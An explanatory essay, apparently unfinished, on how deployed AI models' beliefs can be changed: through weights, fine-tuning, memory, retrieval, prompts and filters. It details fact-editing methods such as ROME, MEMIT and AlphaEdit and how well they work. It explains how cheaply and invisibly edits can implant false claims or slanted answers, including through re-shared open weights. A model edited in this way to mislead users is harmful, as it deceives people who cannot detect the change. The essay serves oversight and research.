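# Who should be allowed to edit what a deployed AI model believes

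## What it means for a model to believe something, and the ways to change it

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are products that companies build around one. Many people now ask chatbots the factual questions they once took to a search engine or an encyclopedia. The company that made the model can change its answers after release, as can the organisation that runs it and, in some cases, a stranger with a copy. A change may correct a mistake or favour one account of events over another, and the person asking usually cannot tell that anyone has changed the answer.

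On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the raid, and it answered "That didn't happen." The version *Wired* used had training data only up to September 2024. On 5 January researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question and got the correct answer. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the researchers argue that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained ChatGPT in two days. More likely, ChatGPT searched the web the second time but not the first.

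Chance alone can also produce two different answers. *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a study in which researchers gave ChatGPT each of a set of research hypotheses ten times in identical words. In 2025 it judged 72.9% of them correctly on all ten tries, up from 66.3% a year earlier, and for several hypotheses it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. Someone at OpenAI could also have rewritten the chatbot's instructions between the 3rd and the 5th, and an outsider who has only the two answers cannot rule that out.

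### Weights, training and deployment

A model holds what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine what it outputs for a given input. To answer a question, the program turns the words into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a score for every word or piece of a word that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves a little randomness, so the same prompt can produce "true" on one run and "false" on another.

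Training sets a model's weights. The developer (the company or laboratory that makes the model) has it guess each next word in a vast body of text. A calculation then determines how far, and in which direction, to adjust every weight so that the guess would have been better. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, contrasted this with teaching a person. A teacher can correct a student who thinks two plus two is five just by telling them it is four, without specifying the connections in the student's brain, but training has to specify all of a model's connections. When a finished model gets something wrong, its developer does not know which of the billions of weights to adjust.

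*A Philosophy of Model Editing* (ICLR Blogposts) describes a fact in a network as "enacted" rather than stored, meaning that the arithmetic as a whole reliably produces the word "Paris" when the network is asked where the Eiffel Tower is. No line in the file of weights reads "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Changing one fact can disturb neighbouring facts because they depend on the same weights.

A model is deployed when somebody puts its finished weights on servers and lets people use it. Answering questions doesn't change the weights, which stay the same until somebody alters or replaces them. The deployer, who runs the model in a product and sets its instructions, may be the developer or somebody else. For instance, the US General Services Administration runs America.gov, a government chatbot, on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The chatbot's answers on politics changed within hours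 of its launch, as Stan reported in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (2026). Some developers keep their weights private and offer access to a hosted model as a service. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and republish.

A deployed model's knowledge becomes more outdated over time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026), the company was still offering Claude Haiku 4.5 in November 2026, though the model's reliable knowledge ended in January 2025. The deployer supplies newer information as text. The model receives standing instructions, fetched documents and the user's question as one long passage, and it answers using both that passage and its weights. Someone who wants a different answer can therefore change the weights, change the input, or intercept the output.

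### What counts as a belief

A model's belief is a stable tendency to assert a claim, and to reason from it, across differently worded prompts. This definition doesn't imply that the model is conscious. ChatGPT's denial of the Maduro raid may not qualify, since a single answer isn't enough to show a stable tendency.

Testing whether a model asserts a claim is easier than testing whether it reasons from it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) counts a model as believing a claim if, when asked directly, it consistently outputs that claim or text that fits with it, a definition close to one by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. To test reasoning as well, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on the false claim that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe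 temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A model that states 450°F but codes the oven for 350°F has learned to repeat the claim without believing it. The researchers also argued with the model about its implanted claims, and compared its internal activity on those claims with its activity on true statements.

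Philosophers often require more than behaviour before they attribute a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards that an internal state should meet: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the prior question of whether anything inside a model represents the world, since a program might predict text about Paris without regard to what the text means. Some researchers doubt that models have beliefs settled enough to edit. The behavioural definition leaves the philosophical question open, but it suits the study of edits because users encounter only a model's behaviour.

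The definition describes something real, at least in strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took 500 cases in each of three fields and gave a range of models 16 differently framed requests about each case. The medical cases were patients who might need a test for kidney disease, and the requests were for responses such as a probability, a yes-or-no decision or a bet at stated odds. The researchers used some of a model's responses to infer its degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and then used that number to predict the responses they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

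Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to the underlying model or to a single conversation. They let a model reason, then split the conversation into independent branches and questioned the model in each. Its beliefs shifted meaningfully during the reasoning, so a belief can be present in one conversation but absent from the underlying model. Editing the weights affects every conversation, while adding a sentence to the instructions affects only the conversations that open with it.

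### Where someone can change an answer

| Place | Who can reach it | How long the change lasts | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact edit in the weights | Developer; anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Until someone alters or replaces the weights; copies inherit it | Slightly different numbers, which show up in a comparison with the original file |
| Fine-tuning | The same people, plus customers where the developer sells fine-tuning | The same | Many different numbers, or a small add-on file; sometimes a new version name |
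| Attached memory | Whoever keeps the list; for personal memory, the user | Until someone deletes the entry | A readable entry |
| Retrieval | Deployer, through sources and search rules; publishers of the sources; users who switch on search or supply a document | One answer at a time, while the source stands | Links beside the answer, if the product shows them |
| System prompt | Deployer | Until someone rewrites it | Text, with a date if the deployer keeps old versions; nothing in the weights |
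| Output filter | Deployer | Until someone switches it off | A stock refusal or a missing name; the rule itself is usually private |

A fact edit is a change to a model's weights, or to a memory attached to the model, that aims to change one answer and leave the rest alone. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare edits to the weights with broader training. Full fine-tuning takes thousands of examples and alters every weight, whereas an edit can work from a single example, and ROME, a prominent method, alters one matrix in one layer. Editing the weights adds no parts and doesn't slow the model, so the edit can't be detected from the model's size or speed. Users of a hosted model also don't have its weights, so they can't compare them with another version. When the weights are open, people can re-share a modified model on platforms such as Hugging Face, even under a name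 close to the original's, and Youssef and colleagues point out that nobody there verifies what the uploader claims to have changed.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. Slocum and colleagues implanted the cake claim by fine-tuning a model on 40,000 invented documents (academic papers, news articles, textbooks) and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages and a marker at the start of each invented document, the model tended to bring up the false claim when answering unrelated questions.

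A model's answers can also change when a developer releases a new version for unrelated reasons. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 identified 17077 as a prime number 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June, while the older GPT-3.5 went from 7.4% to 86.8%. Probably no one wanted this. We cannot tell from one yes-or-no question whether the later GPT-4 had lost a skill or had just become more likely to answer no.

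A memory attached to a model can correct its answers without changing its weights. Mitchell compares it to a notebook of corrections in a student's back pocket. When a question relates to an entry, the entry overrides what the model would otherwise output. Ten thousand entries are less likely to interfere with one another than ten thousand changes to the weights, and whoever maintains the list can read it and delete entries. Mitchell has also considered training a fresh copy of the model to imitate the original model and notebook together, which would move the corrections into the weights and let the notebook start empty. Memory in consumer chatbots is different because it stores notes from a user's past chats and affects only that user.

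Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, for example, describes feeding live vote counts from the Associated Press into ChatGPT for elections in the US and Brazil. The deployer chooses the sources and the rule for when to search, and CJR notes that companies do not disclose how that rule works. An outsider who changes a page that the chatbot fetches may also change its answer.

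The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the deployer puts before every conversation. The one for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes a paragraph stating that Anthropic suspended two newer models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, that it restored access on 1 July, and that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". If Anthropic deletes the paragraph, the next conversation starts without that information. A fact can also move from the prompt into the weights. Willison (2026) found in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the earlier prompt stated that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026.

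Deployers decide how much of a public record their prompts leave. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search off, but not other versions. Outsiders can test old prompts if they are still available. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how *New York Times* reporters recreated earlier versions of Grok from its past prompts. Prompts also tend to change a model's beliefs less deeply than training does. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, prompted models used a false claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, while models trained on the claim mostly held on to it, unless it was absurd.

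A filter blocks or replaces text after the model has produced it, so the model's belief doesn't change. Meta's policy chief described a measure with the same effect in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (Kaplan, 2024). After the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024, Meta programmed its chatbot to give a generic reply to questions about the shooting because it might otherwise get the facts wrong. Kaplan does not describe the mechanism, and a line in the system prompt could have the same effect. Robby Starbuck, who sued Meta for defamation over false output from its chatbot, alleges that the company "fixed" the problem by removing Starbuck's name from written responses, Fortune reported. If so, users stopped seeing the false claim but never saw a correction.

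### Efficacy, generality and specificity

In early 2023, Mitchell gave the example of a model trained before Rishi Sunak became British prime minister. Efficacy is whether an edit changes the target answer, so that the model now answers "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with Sunak. Generality is whether the change holds when the question is reworded, for instance as "Who leads the British government?" Specificity is whether unrelated answers stay the same. If an edit adjusts too few weights, the model may name Sunak only in response to one exact wording, and if it adjusts too many, the model may also name him when asked "Who is the prime minister of India?"

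An edit can meet all three criteria without amounting to a belief. When asked who the prime minister's children are, a model edited to say that Sunak is prime minister should name his, not Boris Johnson's. Mitchell conceded that MEND, an editing method from Mitchell's own group, did not do this well.

### Correcting, updating and taking a side

Editing the model in early 2023 to name Rishi Sunak as the UK's prime minister was an update, because the old answer had been right when the developer gathered the training data. An update can itself become outdated, as this one did when Sunak left office in July 2024.

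Correcting an error means replacing an answer that was always wrong, such as a recommendation to bake cakes at 450°F. Taking a side means choosing one answer to a question on which informed people disagree, often because the answer depends on values. When a user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilization was, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

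The word "fix" is a problem because each of the places in the table can be used for any of these purposes, and someone taking a side has every reason to call their edit a correction. One test is to ask what evidence would show that the new answer is wrong. A list of office-holders would do for Sunak, and an oven and a thermometer would do for the cake. No comparable check exists for the greatest threat to a civilization. The export-control notice in Claude's prompt separates facts from opinions. It gives the dates as fact, then tells the model to describe the controls fairly and offer no personal opinion of them.

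Some requests are only partly factual corrections. Mitchell mentions a publicly available dialogue model whose replies about vaccines were consistently negative, and suggests editing it to be "a little more positive", while granting that this is less clear-cut than a factual update. If the model was making false claims about side effects, replacing those claims is correction. An instruction to be more positive would also change its answers about a particular vaccine on which the evidence is mixed.

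## How one fact is changed in a model's weights

Most methods for editing a single fact build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle). An edit replaces only the object, for instance with Paris. The researchers worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. They chose a layer to edit, found the numbers that represent the subject there, worked out what the layer should output instead, and changed its weights to match.

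### Choosing the layer

GPT-2 XL represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector (a list of numbers), and its 48 layers add to that vector in turn. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier words to later ones, and the feed-forward module works on each word separately.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find out which part of the model supplies "Seattle". They ran the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all the vectors. They ran it again after adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the answer wrong. Then they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring some of the recorded values in one place, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

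Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the correct word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the feed-forward output in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name, raised the probability by 6.6 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 for restoring attention at the same position. The researchers concluded that the middle feed-forward modules retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes processing the subject's name, and they chose layer 18 for their edits.

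Later work weakened the link between tracing and editing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes "surprising differences" between the places tracing picks out and the places where edits work. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the two only partly overlap, and chose their layers by trying out edits. Many people who use ROME don't trace at all. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, used the default layer in EasyEdit, a public library of editing methods. Someone can therefore edit a well-known model without first studying its internals.

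### A layer as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward module contains two matrices (grids of weights). The first turns a word's vector into a longer one, called the key. The second, W, is the only one ROME changes. It multiplies the key k to give a value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the word's vector for later layers to use. At the end of "Space Needle", the key represents the subject and the value carries information the model has stored about it.

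W works something like a lookup table, but every key passes through the same weights. Similar keys therefore produce similar values, and a change meant for one key also changes the values for keys that resemble it.

To get the subject's key, k∗, Meng and colleagues run the model on several short random texts that end in the subject's name and average the keys. To find the new value, v∗, they hold the weights fixed at this stage and adjust the layer's output at the end of the name, in at most 20 small steps, until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

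The last step writes the pair into W:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where L = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗) and C = KKᵀ

The difference v∗ − Wk∗ is the gap between what the layer should output and what it outputs now. The row (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ determines how much of that change each key receives, and the division ensures that k∗ receives all of it. K is a collection of commonly used keys, which Meng and colleagues took from 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Wikipedia articles. C records which components of those keys tend to be large together. Many matrices would send k∗ to v∗, and this formula gives the one that least changes the layer's outputs for the keys in K, measured by total squared error.

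"Rank-one" means the change is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. It can alter every entry in W, but it leaves a regular pattern that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify edited layers.

### A worked example

Real keys have thousands of components, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. Let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), let k∗ = (1, 0), and let v∗ = (0, 3). Before the edit, W sends k∗ to (2, 0), so the gap to v∗ is (−2, 3). A neighbouring subject, whose answer should stay the same, has the key (0.6, 0.8), which W sends to (1.2, 0.8).

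| | C is the identity matrix | C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| C⁻¹k∗ | (1, 0) | (1.33, −0.67) |
| L | (−2, 3) | (−1.5, 2.25) |
| Rows of W′ | (0, 0) and (3, 1) | (0, 1) and (3, −0.5) |
| New output for k∗ | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| New output for the neighbour | (0, 2.6) | (0.8, 1.4) |
| Share of the change that reaches the neighbour | 0.6 | 0.2 |

When C is the identity matrix, the formula treats all directions alike, and the neighbour receives 0.6 of the change because its key's component along k∗ is 0.6. With the other C, the two components tend to rise together in ordinary text, so keys like (0.6, 0.8) are common. The formula then tilts the update away from such keys, so the neighbour receives only 0.2 of the change while k∗ still receives all of it.

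Specificity therefore depends on how much keys overlap, and C can reduce the side effects without removing them. Even a share of 0.2 can matter. Before the edit, the first number in the neighbour's output was the larger one, and after it the second is. The second C also shifts some of the side effects to other keys. The key (0.6, −0.8), which is unusual under the second C, receives 0.6 of the change with the identity matrix but all of it with the second C. An edit could therefore pass a test on familiar subjects and still alter the output for an obscure one.

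In one edit to GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues used their method, ROME, to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model called Curie a physician in various wordings and still wrongly placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The same edit made with MEND, the method from Eric Mitchell's group, moved Millikan into medicine too.

Because the key represents the subject, a ROME edit works in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" start from different subjects, so changing both takes two edits. The key also doesn't contain the relation, so the new object can wrongly appear in answers to other questions about the same subject. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this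 often happened with ROME's successor.

### Many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its edits start to interfere with one another after a few dozen. The successor is MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. It solves for a whole batch of facts together. With the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and their gaps in a matrix R, the change to W is:

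Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

ROME forces the layer to output v∗ exactly, whereas MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones. In the worked example, using the second C as given, MEMIT's formula would move the layer's output for k∗ only four-sevenths of the way to v∗. Whoever runs the edit sets the balance by giving C more or less weight.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 makes a sixth of the required change, layer 4 makes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes the rest. MEMIT recalculates what remains after each layer, because changing one layer alters the input to the next. Each layer contributes a roughly equal part, so no single matrix has to change very much.

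In 2022, researchers used MEMIT to insert 10,000 real facts into GPT-J. The model then gave the intended answer 96.7% of the time, or 89.7% when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the researchers used ROME to insert the facts one at a time, the model gave the intended answer only 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

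### Trained editors, attached memories and editing by context

MEND can change a fact without a theory of where the model stores it. Training a model on one example produces a gradient, the list of adjustments to its weights. Applying that gradient directly tends to disturb much else in the model, so MEND uses a second, smaller network trained to turn the gradient into a more contained update. Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, also describe MALMEN, a later editor of this type that handles large batches of edits better. They caution that trained editors can be sensitive to changes in subject area and to accumulated edits.

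Other methods leave the original weights alone and store edits in an attached memory. SERAC, also from Mitchell's group, is a version of the notebook of corrections. A classifier checks whether a question relates to a stored edit, and a separate set of weights handles the questions that do. GRACE stores corrected internal vectors in a list and substitutes one when the model processes a matching input. WISE keeps the new knowledge in extra weights and uses them for related questions. GRACE and WISE store edits as numbers rather than readable entries, so an auditor would have to question the model to find out what the edits do. An operator can still remove the whole memory and recover the original model.

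IKE looks up relevant examples of how to apply the new fact and places them in the model's context, before the user's question. Like a line in the system prompt, the examples work only while they are there, and they don't change the weights.

### What an edit costs

Youssef and colleagues compare what these methods require with the requirements of ordinary fine-tuning:

| Method | Needs training | Examples per fact | Share of the original weights changed |
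|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | Thousands | 100% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through a small add-on) | Yes | Hundreds | None; adds about 1% |
| MEND | Yes, once | 1 | Up to 4% |
| MALMEN | Yes, once | 1 | Up to 7% |
| ROME | No | 1 | Up to 1% |
| MEMIT | No | 1 | Up to 3.4% |
| IKE | No | 33 | None |

The count of one example for ROME and MEMIT excludes the Wikipedia sample used to estimate C. An editor has to collect that sample only once for each model and can reuse it for every edit.

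A complete ROME edit of GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card. MEND needs about a tenth of a second per edit, but only after hours or days of training. For 10,000 facts in GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured 98 seconds with MEND, 29 minutes with fine-tuning, 7.4 hours with MEMIT and 12.3 hours with ROME. MEND's edits had almost no effect at that scale. MEMIT took under three seconds per fact, and the researchers noted that their program computed the new values one at a time, though it could have computed them in parallel.

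Editing time varies with the hardware, the model and the code. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits take about 9 hours on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model at lower numerical precision. Small batches can take longer per fact. Youssef and colleagues cite a test on LLaMA-7B in which ten facts took almost 170 seconds with MEMIT and less than 7 seconds with an already trained MEND. Even 17 seconds per fact is far less time than retraining a model takes.

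The largest model in any of these experiments was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, and editing it required at least two graphics cards. Leading commercial models may be far bigger, and only their developers can time an edit to them. A developer that can afford to train such a model can also afford to edit it.

The accuracy scores that people still quote for these methods are out of date. Youssef and colleagues give ROME an efficacy of 99.8% and a generality of 88.1%, but those figures are for single edits to GPT-2 XL. In a later test on Llama 3, with 2,000 edits in succession, ROME's efficacy on the same set of questions was 2.0%. The early scores show that one edit to a small model usually works, but they are of little use for predicting how well edits will work on a current model that its developer corrects every week.

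### Protecting what the model already has

The Llama 3 test comes from *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which aims to stop successive edits from eroding a model's other knowledge. ROME and MEMIT limit the damage to existing facts but still allow some. AlphaEdit allows only changes in the null space of a chosen set of existing keys, meaning changes that have no effect on those keys.

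In the worked example, suppose the neighbour (0.6, 0.8) is on the protected list. The only rows that give zero when multiplied by that key are multiples of (0.8, −0.6). Choosing the multiple (1, −0.75) applies the full change to k∗ and leaves the neighbour's output at exactly (1.2, 0.8). (AlphaEdit's full formula also includes a smoothing term, omitted here.) If the list contained a second key pointing in another direction, no nonzero row would give zero with both keys, so the edit could not be made to this W.

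A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so there is more room, but few directions are completely unused. Fang and colleagues take 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the knowledge to protect and treat as free any direction that those facts hardly use. They calculate the protected directions once per model and add one line of code to MEMIT. The extra time per edit is negligible.

After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit's efficacy, which measures how often edits succeed, was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its specificity, which measures how well facts about related subjects are preserved, was also better than MEMIT's, but at 67.9% it was well below the unedited model's 89.5%. The proof that existing knowledge stays the same covers only the sampled keys, and the specificity test used closely related subjects that the sample may not include.

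Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same scores. They found that the method still worked well at 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. Its advantage was uneven across newer model families such as Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, which arrange their layers differently from the models it was built for. A few thousand corrections is plenty for a one-off repair, but not many for a service that relies on editing alone to keep a model current.

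Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, blame the repeated addition, because each added update tends to make the matrix larger and more lopsided, which destabilises later calculations. Their method, MOSE, multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the layer's outputs without stretching them. W therefore keeps the same overall size and balance after any number of edits, but the edits are somewhat less precise. In the worked example, no rotation can turn (2, 0) into (0, 3), because their lengths differ, and the closest it can get is (0, 2). Across three models, Xu and colleagues report a 12% improvement in editing performance over existing methods, with about 96% of the models' general abilities intact.

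### Longer texts and other kinds of model

A news report or a biography is hard to reduce to a subject, a relation and an object. By 2025 researchers could write a whole passage into a model with methods such as UnKE and AnyEdit. *FABLE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a model edited this way could recite a passage about a journalist's career when asked for it, but often failed when asked about a detail in it.

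FABLE first uses question-and-answer pairs drawn from a passage to write individual facts into layers 4 to 6, then adjusts layer 7 so that the model can also produce the whole passage. One test, on a single set of texts, measured how much the wording of a Llama 3 model's answers to detailed questions overlapped with the correct answers. The model scored 53.8 out of 100 when edited with FABLE, 29.2 with AnyEdit, and 12.8 unedited. For reciting the whole passage, it scored 97.8 with FABLE and 93.4 with UnKE. Current methods are thus much better at making a model repeat an account than at making it use the account to answer detailed questions, which matters whether the text is a correction or propaganda.

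Park and Jo tested editing on diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, most confident first, instead of writing from left to right. They found that the best place for an edit was the same as in ordinary models, in the feed-forward modules of the early to middle layers, at the end of the subject's name. Edits worked well when the answer was one word but often failed when it was longer, such as "Inter Miami" for the club Lionel Messi plays for.

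Accuracy fell because the edit had prepared the model to fill in the answer when every position was blank, but after the first round one position was already filled. Including partly filled answers in the search for v∗ restored most of the lost accuracy. The problem mostly didn't show up on the standard test questions because about 98% of their answers were a single token (a word or piece of a word) for the diffusion model LLaDA.

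### What cheap edits mean for oversight

In 2022 Meng and colleagues warned that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias to a model. Editing has since become easier. Youssef and colleagues point out that libraries such as EasyEdit and FastEdit come with example code, so a person with modest programming skills can supply a few facts and edit a model. Anyone who can already write to the weights needs little money or time to change them. A regulator that looks only for large training runs would miss a change that takes seconds on one graphics card. For a hosted model, the practical safeguard is control over which employees can replace the weights file, but an open-weight model has no such safeguard. Users can't be relied on to catch an edit either, because an edited model answers as quickly as before and most of what it says stays the same.

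The choice of method also affects what an auditor can find later. SERAC stores a correction as a sentence that an auditor can read, while ROME merges it into a weight matrix as a column and a row of numbers, which can't be read as text. A developer who saves the column and row when making the edit can subtract them later, and can file them with the name of whoever requested the change. Saving them takes almost no effort, whereas an investigator who has only the edited weights must work out from them what was changed.

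## How well an edit corrects an error

Researchers developed fact editing as a way to correct a model's mistakes with little computation, and in early tests it worked almost every time. Edits to the weights did much worse in later tests that were closer to ordinary use. An edited model often gives the new answer to one question but doesn't use it in answering others. With most methods, a thousand successive corrections ruin the model.

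### What else should change

In 2024 Jakub Pachocki replaced Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this change to show what a good edit involves. If a model still names Sutskever, the edit should correct its answer to "Who is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI?" in any wording, including yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions. It should also correct the answer to the reversed question, which company has Pachocki as its chief scientist. A single ROME edit doesn't correct the reversed question, because it works only from subject to object.

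Other questions depend on the fact without mentioning either name. When asked where OpenAI's chief scientist was born, the model should now answer Poland instead of Russia. This requires combining two facts, who holds the post and where that person was born, and harder questions require combining more. The edit should not change the model's answer to "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?"

### Why the right result can be unclear

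The same edit doesn't specify whether Sutskever left OpenAI or took another job there, so we can't tell from the edit alone how the model should answer "Where does Ilya Sutskever work?" Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that such gaps are common. Model editing inherits the problem of belief revision, which is how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs after learning something new. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on a solution.

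Suppose someone updates a model's answer about Beyoncé's latest album from *Renaissance* to *Cowboy Carter*. Its count of her studio albums should rise to eight, and it should still say she was born in Texas. It is less clear how the edit should affect its estimate of how many songs she has written, or its answer on whether she has written a country album. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, it should revise the probability that the species is venomous, but even biologists may reasonably disagree about how much.

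Edits also usually come without a source or evidence. A developer may want a model to accept every correction from its own staff and resist false claims from users, but the standard tests don't distinguish staff corrections from users' false claims.

Hase and colleagues also question whether models have beliefs that anyone can edit. A model learns from text by many authors and may imitate different ones in different contexts, so an edit might change its answer in one context but not in another. Later training rewards truthful and consistent answers, which may give a model views of its own, but nobody knows to what extent. Smolin and Wilder have since found that a strong model's responses mostly fit a single degree of belief, which makes this doubt less serious.

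They also see no obvious reason why a few more training steps on "Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter*" should make a model sensibly revise everything related to it, and this doubt is harder to answer. Models learn to predict text from a fixed collection, so nothing in their training requires them to revise old beliefs when the world changes. Editing confidence is similarly difficult because a model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by adding the words "I am 80% sure", and an edit to one may leave the other unchanged.

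To measure the problem, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They took people and facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made some facts depend on others, so that where a person studied affected their likely occupation. They trained a small model with 83 million weights on text they generated about this world. They also fitted a statistical model to the same text to calculate the correct probability of each claim before and after an edit.

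They then edited the language model with a small fine-tuning update. When the edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model gave the edited fact correctly 100% of the time and the dependent fact 1% of the time. In one case, it learned that a person had studied at a different university but didn't update its answer about that person's most likely occupation. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might do better, since this one was tiny and had not learned basic logic.

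### Tests on real mistakes

Huang and colleagues noticed that popular tests of editing didn't check whether the model had been wrong before the edit. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights could already answer between 37% and 61% of the questions in three such tests correctly. The researchers therefore turned Wikidata entries into questions and, for each of three models, kept the ones that the model got wrong. They sampled about 2,000 errors per model and tried seven methods of correcting them.

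FT-M, a restricted form of fine-tuning, scored almost 100% on the older tests but corrected only about 60% of the errors in two of the three models. The best results on the original questions came from GRACE, which stores corrections in an attached memory, and from putting the new fact in the prompt.

Every method except the prompt gave at most a slight improvement on reworded, reversed, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and some made the model less accurate. Most methods also reduced accuracy on questions that required up to six steps of reasoning. The unedited models got some of these questions right even though they had the underlying fact wrong, perhaps because they had memorised the final answers.

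Specificity was also poor. On two of the models, every method except FT-M and the prompt left fewer than 40% of the answers to other questions about the same subject unchanged. A company that corrected the name of its chief scientist in this way could easily change the model's answer about its chief executive.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of the earlier success came from how researchers scored edits. They collected 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets and corrected a model's errors one at a time, starting from the original model each time. Averaged over six methods, the Llama 2 model then answered correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier research. Harder questions explain little of this gap, because scores on two older editing tests also fell, from about 96% to 44% and 56%, under the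 stricter scoring.

One flaw in the usual scoring is teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words before it predicts each new one. If the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the scorer supplies "Wilhelm Conrad" and checks whether "Röntgen" comes next. The model can get credit for the surname even if it would have started with someone else's name without that help.

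The usual scoring also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any mistakes that follow. One edited model produced the expected "April 1st" but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In a test on Llama 3, letting the model finish its answer lowered ROME's score from 78.3% to 55.6%.

These tests also show why GRACE did well for Huang and colleagues but badly for Yang and colleagues, who measured a success rate of 1.2% on Llama 2. GRACE applies a correction only when the input closely matches the one it stored. When Yang and colleagues put ordinary task instructions before the question, GRACE's score on Llama 3 fell from 99.6% to 3.6%, even with the output still cut to length. Real users don't repeat the editor's exact wording, so the lower figure better indicates how GRACE would perform in a product.

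### Many corrections in a row

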